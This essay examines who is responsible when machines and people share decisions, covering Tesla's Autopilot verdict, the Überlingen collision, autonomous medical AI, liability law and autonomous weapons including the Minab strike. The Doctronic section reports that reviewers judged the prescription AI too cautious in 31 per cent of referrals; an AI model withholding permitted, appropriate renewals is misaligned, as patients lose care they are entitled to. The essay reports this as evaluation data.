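Whether it is acceptable to authorise a new self-driving car depends on what the car replaces. Banning it would lead to more deaths if it would otherwise replace ordinary drivers, since it has half as many serious crashes as they do, but so would authorising it if it takes passengers from a safer robotaxi. Abbott would judge a human driver by what a computer would have done, while the British proposal uses a careful human driver as the standard for the computer. The British standard works better as a condition for entering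 the market than as a permanent measure of how safe a car ought to be. Ministers will have to report on the performance of self-driving cars every year, which would give them the evidence to raise the minimum standard.

Berz pointed out that a good average in medical AI can hide harm to a minority. One of the draft principles addresses the same problem in self-driving cars. Under this principle, the cars should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to a particular group of road users. A car that saved many drivers but hit more cyclists would have difficulty meeting that standard.

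### A driver who only supervises

A person using driver assistance remains responsible even while the car steers itself. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

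In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury decided in August 2025 that McGee was 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee settled separately with the victims' side. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main complaints about the design were that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for and did too little to make sure they were paying attention. The victims' lawyers also argued that the name "Autopilot" exaggerated what the system could do.

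The jury valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo, as Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports. Tesla's 33 per cent share comes to about $19.5 million and $23.1 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. This brings Tesla's total to about $243 million, nearly twice the value of all the losses.

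In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, holding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. Applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

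Business groups make the fullest case for Tesla in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They point out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also argue that the technologies the jury thought Tesla should have included were not customary at the time, and that automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane might have made the car brake for hazards that weren't there and be hit from behind.

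The tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper* also relied on custom and lost. Florida law requires courts to judge a design by the knowledge available when the manufacturer made the product, but a safety feature can be feasible before it is customary. The argument about false braking is better, because new accidents caused by a precaution count against requiring it. That argument is less persuasive against restricting Autopilot to the roads Tesla designed it for.

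The bystanders could recover because they had done nothing wrong, but McGee would probably have recovered nothing if he had been injured himself. Marquette Law School explains that in most states a driver who is mostly to blame cannot claim against the manufacturer, and that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. A manufacturer can therefore sell a system that tempts drivers to stop paying attention, and owe them nothing if they are hurt as a result.

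Whether a lapse of attention is an offence depends on who is responsible for watching the road. In an authorised self-driving car under the British Act, McGee would not have been guilty of careless driving for looking for a phone, provided that he left the accelerator alone and the car had not signalled him to take over.

### Why pilots follow the collision warning

Aviation rules go further than letting a person stop watching. In one kind of emergency, they require pilots to follow the machine even if an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite.

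On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing cargo plane were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling traffic at two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and part of the system that would have warned him of a conflict. Both aircraft carried a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend.

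| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerted both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeated his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. All 71 people on board died. Germany's accident investigators reported in 2004 that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the TCAS instruction. They also blamed the rules governing TCAS, which were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's own manual put the controller's instructions first and treated TCAS as an additional aid.

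Either plan would probably have worked if everyone had followed it. The Tupolev would have climbed away from the Boeing if both crews had obeyed TCAS, and would have passed about 1,000 feet below it if both had ignored TCAS. The aircraft collided because the crews followed different plans. Neither crew knew what the other was doing, and the controller did not know what TCAS had told them. With 36 seconds left, the crews had no time to work out which source to trust more.

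This is why regulators had to decide in advance which instruction takes priority. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, made clear that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Under international procedures, the controller is not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from the others affected from the time the pilot reports that she is following TCAS until the manoeuvre is over.

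The TCAS precedent supports deferring to a machine when several people have to act together within seconds. Reading a lung scan is different, because a radiologist who overrides the machine does not make it dangerous to follow its correct diagnosis of another patient. TCAS also takes priority only for a single manoeuvre, after which the crew returns to the controller's instructions. Millar and Kerr's case for deferring to expert robots was also strongest when there was no time to compare reasons, but it relied on the machine's better record. At Überlingen, the crews needed a rule about which instruction to follow even if the controller's advice was as good as the machine's.

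The accident also had different consequences for the controller and for the people who had shaped his work. A man whose wife and children had died on the Tupolev killed the controller in 2004. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the company that ran the control centre, of negligent homicide. Investigators had found that Skyguide's management tolerated having only one controller on duty at night.

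### Medicine without a doctor's approval

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, a program that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, without a doctor interpreting the images. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes of a patient with diabetes, and the program reports whether she has more than mild retinopathy. If so, the clinic refers her to an eye specialist. If not, she returns for another test in a year.

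The company tested the program on 900 people. It correctly identified 87.2 per cent of those with the disease and 90.7 per cent of those without it. The researchers had set targets of 85 and 82.5 per cent beforehand. A numerical standard is practical here because the disease is common among people with diabetes and experts can check the program's answers using better images. Fatal crashes are far rarer, so measuring their rate takes many millions of miles of driving.

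Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, has argued that the maker of an autonomous system should accept liability for its errors when clinics use it as intended, and the company carries malpractice insurance. The clinic still has to test the right patients, take usable photographs and make the referral. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reproduces a similar American Medical Association policy, which says developers of autonomous clinical AI "must accept this liability" and maintain suitable insurance, because they are in the best position to deal with the system's failures. Tyroch's own resolution would go further by having the association draft laws against using AI in place of a doctor to prescribe.

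Utah has been testing such a substitute since January 2026. An AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding injections and drugs for pain or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine, and the system checks it against a prescription database. The system cannot prescribe a new drug or change the treatment, and it passes uncertain cases to a doctor.

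Under the plan, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug category before the AI can act alone in that category, and the company then checks a random 10 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). But about seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in its first phase, with "doctors in the loop". The liability arrangements were therefore in place before the AI had begun to decide on its own.

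In the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the rest, which raised agreement to 97 per cent. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, and both doctors would disagree with about 22 of them. When the AI referred a case to a doctor on clinical grounds instead of renewing, reviewers thought it too cautious 31 per cent of the time. These figures measure agreement with Doctronic's own doctors, not patient outcomes. Utah has started an independent review.

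Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state agrees not to take action against Doctronic for automatic renewal, which would otherwise be unlicensed practice. Patients keep every right to sue, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state offices involved.

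Doctronic has also bought a malpractice policy that covers the AI. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk", whether or not the AI causes a patient's problem. The licence in *Sampson* did the reverse, leaving interpretation and diagnosis to the clinic. But a liability policy normally pays only when the insured is legally liable. If the AI renews a blood-pressure drug for a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail, she would still have to prove that Doctronic was careless or its product defective. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls the law on this unsettled and advises doctors to consider their own exposure.

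A renewal may carry the name of a doctor who has never spoken to the patient and relies entirely on the AI. The agreement protects that doctor from professional discipline for lending her name, but not from a patient's lawsuit, because it leaves all the patient's remedies intact. Unless Doctronic's insurance also covers her, she could become a moral crumple zone, a person held responsible for the AI's mistakes.

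In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter objecting to the pilot. The board wanted the pilot suspended and complained that it had learned of the scheme only after it began. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board.

### Laws that keep somebody answerable

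The EU's new Product Liability Directive closes one of the gaps that a patient faces under the English Act of 1987. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so the patient need not prove that the maker was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale, and a maker whose product develops unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. The maker also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after sale if the defect came from an update under the maker's control.

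The directive also helps patients prove their case. If a patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove, but the patient must still show that the presumed fact is likely. The maker can try to rebut these presumptions.

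Under the directive, another party's fault does not reduce what a maker owes a victim. If a court applying it had found Tesla's car defective, Tesla would have owed Angulo all of his compensation and would have had to seek McGee's share from him. The directive would not have required Tesla to pay punitive damages. A victim's own carelessness can still reduce the award, so McGee would have remained in a weak position.

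The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so a borrower cannot use it to claim compensation when a machine wrongly refuses a loan. A product is also not defective merely because a better one exists. The maker of a program that finds 80 per cent of tumours does not become liable for the tumours it misses when a competitor's program finds 90 per cent. This rule is more lenient than the test Abbott proposes for people.

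California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "used" extends the law to hospitals and doctors as well as software companies. Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or blame another person.

California's AB 316 creates no new liability. A hospital that lets a program clear scans cannot defend itself by arguing that the program acted on its own, but it can show that it chose the program carefully and checked its results. The patient still has to prove negligence or a defect. Courts already refuse to treat software as a person who can take the blame, so the law's main use may be to stop lawyers from spending a trial on that defense.

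### How far liability follows control

If the hospital in the earlier example let its program decide all 1,000 scans, the radiologist would sign none of the program's 100 errors. A patient whose tumour the program missed might again be unable to sue anyone successfully if the hospital had tested the program properly and it was as accurate as its maker had promised. Even under the EU directive, a single error is weak evidence of a defect in a program known to misread one scan in ten.

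The patient has lost less than it seems, because many of the errors in reports the radiologist used to sign gave patients no claim either. Without a radiologist, the patient can no longer argue that a particular doctor should have looked again at a particular scan. The patient's lawyer would instead have to argue that the hospital should not have let the program decide, and so would have to attack a policy that gives most patients a better result.

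The hospital and the maker still decide which patients the program is suitable for, how cautious to make it and when to withdraw it, and negligence law can apply to those choices. A court would have good reason to hold a hospital liable for using a program on children after testing it only on adults. It would have much less reason if the program missed an unusual tumour in the kind of patient it was tested on.

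A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in Britain would be better off than this patient, because the car's insurer would have to pay her without proof of fault, even though it had no part in the driving. She had no more control over the car than the patient had over the software, and the car's maker may have been just as careful. Parliament extended drivers' compulsory insurance to cover self-driving cars, but it has not required anything similar for software that reads scans.

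## How does the conflict arise in decisions to use military force?

A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in Britain can claim from its insurer, but a civilian injured by a foreign army usually has nobody to sue. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States and companies that had built the ship's weapons system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeal court dismissed the case. American law bars claims against the government over wartime combat, and the court gave the companies the same protection. The United States later paid compensation without admitting liability.

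In war, a state is responsible to other states for what its forces do. A soldier who deliberately attacks civilians commits a war crime, but one who makes an honest mistake about a target generally does not. A commander is also criminally liable for subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. That rule applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, which a machine cannot do. Similarly, a hospital cannot be vicariously liable for its software.

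An officer who approves a mistaken strike in good faith faces less legal risk than a radiologist who misses a tumour. After American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges. The dispute over control in war concerns who may decide to kill more than who is liable.

### Precautions and control

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions that people who plan or decide on an attack must take. They must:

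- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians
- not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military

When Britain ratified the protocol, it took "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. The United States has not ratified it but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

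If a commander has two systems that would achieve the same military result, and one misidentifies fewer civilians, Article 57 gives her a strong reason to use that one. Lawyers usually read the article as covering only the weapons an army already has, so it is weaker than Hand's ruling on the tugs, which could require an owner to buy a radio.

The other demand is for "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. On a strict reading, a person must judge each attack, while a looser reading lets her judge a class of attacks in advance by deciding what kind of target the system may hit, where and for how long. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a looser test in 2018, under which the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands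 both the system and her own responsibility for it.

Governments use different terms for the human role in decisions to use force, and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several of them. British military policy refers to "appropriate human oversight" and, in a related document, to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles require appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility. None of these phrases settles whether a person must look at each target.

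### When nobody can check in time

Suppose an army is under fire from rocket launchers mounted on lorries. Each launcher fires and drives off within a minute. An officer needs two minutes to study the images. By then the launcher may have joined other traffic, so she sometimes approves a strike on the wrong lorry. An autonomous system can strike within seconds, while the launcher is still where it fired. Over a month, the army's sensors pick out 200 lorries, of which 150 are launchers and 50 are civilian.

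| Arrangement | Launchers hit | Civilian lorries hit |
|---|---|---|
| The officer approves each strike | 110 | 10 |
| The system strikes alone | 140 | 4 |
| The officer approves a strike only when she is certain | 60 | 1 |
| The system strikes alone, but only in areas that civilians have left | 90 | 1 |

If the only options are to require the officer's approval or to use the unrestricted system, Article 57 favours the system because it hits more launchers and fewer civilians. The strict version of human control still prohibits using the system.

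The officer can reduce civilian harm further by holding fire whenever she is unsure, but this leaves 80 more launchers intact than the unrestricted system does. If their rockets fall on a town, her caution could cause more civilian deaths than it prevents. Article 57 lets a commander consider this, because what is feasible depends partly on military circumstances.

A system restricted to evacuated areas does as little harm to civilians as the cautious officer and hits 30 more launchers. A commander has judged the class of attacks, though nobody has judged each lorry. The looser version of human control therefore removes much of the conflict, but the restricted system misses 50 launchers that the unrestricted one would have hit.

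The duty to cancel an attack is harder to satisfy. If the system fires within seconds, nobody has time to notice that a lorry is carrying schoolchildren, so the system would have to recognise this and stop itself. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that even targeting software that only advises may produce targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

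An army would also struggle to fill in this table. Unlike a hospital following up its patients, it often cannot learn who was in a lorry it has destroyed. Its enemy will try to fool the system, for example by disguising launchers as water tankers, so the system may not stay as accurate as it was in trials.

The little evidence from real strikes does not show that AI has made them more accurate. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examines American strikes in Somalia around the introduction of Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme. Civilian harm rose, and Shabibi found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This does not prove that the AI caused the rise, because the military could have changed its targets or tactics at the same time. But anyone who cites Article 57 in favour of a machine needs evidence that it harms fewer civilians.

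### Arkin's case for machines

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, argues in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and later articles that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can wait to be fired on before deciding that someone is hostile. It does not shoot out of fear, anger or revenge. It can also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.

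Arkin cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. He also cites the *Vincennes*, whose crew reported that an airliner was descending towards them when the ship's computer had correctly recorded it climbing. He attributes such errors partly to people's tendency to fit new information into the story they already expect.

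His proposed design includes an "ethical governor", a component that blocks an attack unless it satisfies rules derived from the laws of war. Some rules, such as a ban on firing within a set distance of a hospital, suit this approach. A judgement about whether expected civilian deaths are excessive is much harder to program, because the law does not specify how many deaths a given military advantage can justify.

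Arkin thinks there may be a moral duty to use even imperfect robots if they would save civilian lives, but he has supported a moratorium until researchers can show that they would. His argument has the same structure as Millar and Kerr's case for expert robots. Both depend on robots measurably outperforming humans, which nobody has yet demonstrated in ordinary combat.

### Sparrow's objection

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers three candidates for a death that an autonomous weapon causes wrongly:

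- The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly. The more it learns and decides for itself, the less they can predict or control what it does.
- The commander ordered its use but did not choose the target. Blaming her for the machine's choice would be unfair if she could not have foreseen it.
- The machine made the choice, but nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense, because it cannot suffer.

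Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical because no one would be responsible for their errors. His objection would hold even if the weapons made fewer errors.

Commanders already take responsibility for weapons they cannot fully predict, such as artillery shells that land off target. Sparrow replies that a shell does not choose its target. But people can fairly blame a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market after engineers have tested it only in open desert. Sparrow's objection is more convincing when everyone has been careful and the weapon still kills a civilian. Soldiers also kill civilians through honest mistakes for which no one is culpable, but a soldier can at least explain what she saw and why she fired.

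### The limits the Red Cross wants

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, recommended new rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and all autonomous weapons that target people. They would limit other autonomous weapons by type of target and by the area, duration and scale of use. Armies could use these weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene.

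These limits make the commander's advance judgement more reliable by narrowing what can happen after she switches the weapon on. They resemble the restrictions on the system in the example, which strikes vehicles in evacuated areas, though the ICRC might still object to that system because every launcher has a crew.

The ICRC's case rests on more than accuracy. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), its legal adviser Georgia Hinds says of leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm, "That's not something that you can fix with better technology". She also says that the commander remains accountable, since nobody can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law. That answers Sparrow as a matter of law, but he would still ask whether holding the commander accountable is fair.

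### The UN talks

Before talks in Geneva in November 2026, the ICRC, supported by the UN secretary-general and the Pope, asked governments to draft binding rules within a year. They were held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. The talks ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

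The countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, and a group of government experts will report in 2028. The text does not settle whether the instrument will be binding. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria wanted such rules but softened their positions at the end because they feared getting nothing.

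The existing laws of war, including the duty to take precautions, still apply to autonomous weapons. But there is no shared rule about how much a person must do.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy does not require a person to approve each target. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

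The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials must verify, among other things, that testing is realistic and that the weapon will stop or request instructions if it cannot stay within the intended time and area. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

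Supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people are exempt from the senior review. For bases and crewed ships or vehicles, the exemption covers defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for ordinary responses. In those cases, the directive comes close to accepting that the military should use a system nobody can check in time.

A semi-autonomous weapon is also exempt from the review if the military intends it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons capable of full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because of how policy requires people to use them. The same missile can therefore change category without any change to its hardware.

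The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued in June 2026, requires an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was due in early September, but it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The memorandum is also meant to stop any company from disabling an AI system that the military depends on, or materially modifying it without the government's approval. If this succeeds, developers will have less control over how the military uses their products, and there will be less reason to blame them for that use.

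Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary a week after the order, worried that a hasty revision could shorten testing or reduce human judgement. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would put the directive's main phrase into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it does not describe what that judgement would look like.

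The military is preparing to use more of these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, and an internal memo in early December set deadlines for settling its details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Reports put the number of children killed at 120 or slightly more.

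Bloomberg gave the fullest account of what caused the school strike, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan's headline mentions only AI, although it was one of several contributing factors in this account. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, which now runs on Palantir software, had recommended the site as a target.

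Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call, though this was his opinion and not the finding of an inquiry.

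The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Several facts that matter for judging responsibility therefore remain unestablished:

- whether Maven picked out the school itself or repeated an error that people had put in a database
- what Claude contributed, if anything
- who approved the strike, what they saw and how long they had
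- whether anyone had the information to recognise the school and ignored it

Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds on average, but this average does not measure how long anyone spent on a given target. If 20 teams shared the work equally, each would have had nearly half an hour per target, and planners may have studied some targets for months.

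Directive 3000.09 might not have helped even if everyone had followed it. It excludes systems that are not weapons, probably including software that only recommends targets. A Tomahawk aimed at a site that a person has approved does not select its own target, and a strike like this formally has a human in the loop already.

If the reports are right, the person and the machine involved in the Minab strike may both have relied on the same outdated information, so the case doesn't show that either one spoiled or overrode a better decision by the other. An officer affected by automation bias might have approved the target too readily, but a careful officer who checked it against the same old images could have made the same mistake. A recent photograph of the site would have been more useful than another person's approval. If whoever approved the strike had no such photograph and no time to ask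 for one, blaming that person alone would make them a moral crumple zone, and much of the responsibility would lie with the people who cut the staff and set the pace.

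## What can justify accepting poorer results to keep people in charge?

A human check that improves results needs no further justification. Keeping people in charge is harder to justify when it makes results worse, as it does with the radiologist. Her overrides of the program result in ten fewer correct decisions in every 1,000, and working without it results in 200 fewer. People who would accept such losses have reasons other than average accuracy. The strength of the justification depends heavily on who bears the loss, because it is easier to justify accepting a worse result for yourself than imposing one on somebody else.

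### Someone who can give reasons

A woman who loses her unemployment benefit may want to put her case to somebody who understands it, hear why she lost and argue back, as well as get a correct decision. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, and that it is too simple to say that people decide badly and machines would do better.

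Aziz Huq, an American law professor, doubts that this amounts to a right. His *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) observed that European law had adopted such a right and American law was moving towards it, but that no jurisdiction had defined it precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he found each possible justification inadequate. He would give people a right to better decisions, whether a human or a machine makes them. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, considers the reasons for the GDPR's version, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all counts.

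One difficulty is that a person may make a decision without supplying the reasons for it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to have an AI draft its rulings on contested unemployment claims. The program would use the hearing transcript and the evidence to recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and sign it if she agreed. If she disagreed, she would revise it, and the state would investigate the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

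The claimant would get written reasons and a human signature, but the referee would not have worked out those reasons herself. Five minutes is very little time to learn a case well enough to defend the result. Even so, a claimant who is behind on her rent might prefer this quick ruling to a slow one that the referee wrote herself.

She could also get an answer from a person later. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. With such a right, the program could decide first, and a claimant who thought it was wrong could argue her case to a person. The claim to reasons can therefore justify paying for appeals, but it is much harder to use it to justify a less accurate first decision. If referees decided 700 of 1,000 claims correctly and the program decided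 900 correctly, insisting on referees would give every claimant a human explanation but produce 200 more mistakes.

### A judge who could be in the dock

The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) offer a reason that does not depend on explanations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, they argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves, a principle they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a man of theft could one day face a jury, and knowing this should affect how she judges him. A program does not face that prospect, so they suggest that the legal system will not be ready for robot jurors until it has robot defendants.

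Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, give a "deontic" reason for keeping people in charge, one that rests on duty rather than consequences. They say it would hold even if machines became superior in every utilitarian sense. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A programmer could make a system reduce some sentences, but Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would presumably not count that as mercy.

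One reply is that the exchange of roles matters because of its effects, such as restraint and respect for the accused. If a court could secure those by other means, such as limits on sentences and a generous right of appeal, it might not need a judge who could stand trial. Judges have also often shown mercy unfairly. A judge may more easily imagine herself in the place of a defendant who resembles her, and in the bail study the weaker judges gave more weight to race.

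Suppose that juries convict 20 of every 1,000 innocent defendants and a program would convict ten. Keeping juries would then mean convicting ten more of every 1,000 innocent defendants for the sake of a principle meant to protect them. One answer is to let each defendant choose, but that works only if the right to a jury belongs to the defendant alone. American law treats the jury as partly a public institution. In *Singer v. United States* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a defendant has no constitutional right to give up a jury when the prosecutor or the judge objects.

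The public may have its own interest in who convicts defendants, and people could reasonably accept some additional errors to protect that interest. How many errors to accept is a political question, and the ten people are still harmed even if the reason is called a duty. The argument is also much weaker outside punishment. The bail judges' task was to predict misconduct, and their bad overrides harmed victims of crime, among others. Mercy has no role when a radiologist decides whether a spot is a tumour.

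### Refusing the machine

A patient has a stronger claim when the only person she puts at risk is herself. In *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (2002), a paralysed woman wanted her doctors to switch off the ventilator that kept her alive, and they were unwilling. The High Court held that she was competent to decide and that the hospital was treating her unlawfully. She moved to another hospital, which switched off the ventilator, and she died. If a competent adult may refuse the treatment that keeps her alive, she may surely choose a reader who is right 70 per cent of the time over one who is right 90 per cent.

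The hospital may not have to provide that reader. The right to refuse treatment protects her body, and a program that analyses a stored image does not touch her. She can refuse the scan, but apart from the data protection rules on fully automated decisions, English law gives her no obvious right to have the scan and veto the software. In *R (Burke) v General Medical Council* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that a patient cannot require a doctor to provide treatment that the doctor considers clinically inappropriate. By analogy, a hospital could probably decline to offer a reading by a radiologist alone if it reasonably thought that method unsafe.

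Her choice may also affect other people. A radiologist who reads her scan from scratch has less time for the next patient, though the hospital could charge her for the extra time or make her wait. The risk of infection is more serious than the delay. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended software as an alternative to human readers when screening adults' chest X-rays for tuberculosis. If a patient insists on a less accurate human reader who misses the disease, she may infect her family, who never agreed to the risk.

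Suppose the hospital agrees to a patient's request that the radiologist read her scan without the program, and the radiologist misses a tumour. Her refusal is a good defence to the complaint that the radiologist should have used the program, but it does not excuse a careless reading. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 prevent hospitals from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence, whatever the patient has signed. The radiologist may therefore use the method she consented to, but must use it with the same care as any other.

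An American case shows how refusing treatment can still reduce the damages awarded for a doctor's negligence. In *Shorter v. Drury* (1985), a Jehovah's Witness signed a form refusing blood transfusions before an operation to remove a fetus that had died. The surgeon negligently tore her uterus, and she continued to refuse blood and bled to death. The jury put the damages at $412,000 but attributed 75 per cent of the fault to the refusal, which left $103,000. The Washington Supreme Court upheld that division. A court that followed this decision might make a radiologist who carelessly missed a tumour pay only part of the damages if the patient had refused the use of a program that would have caught it.

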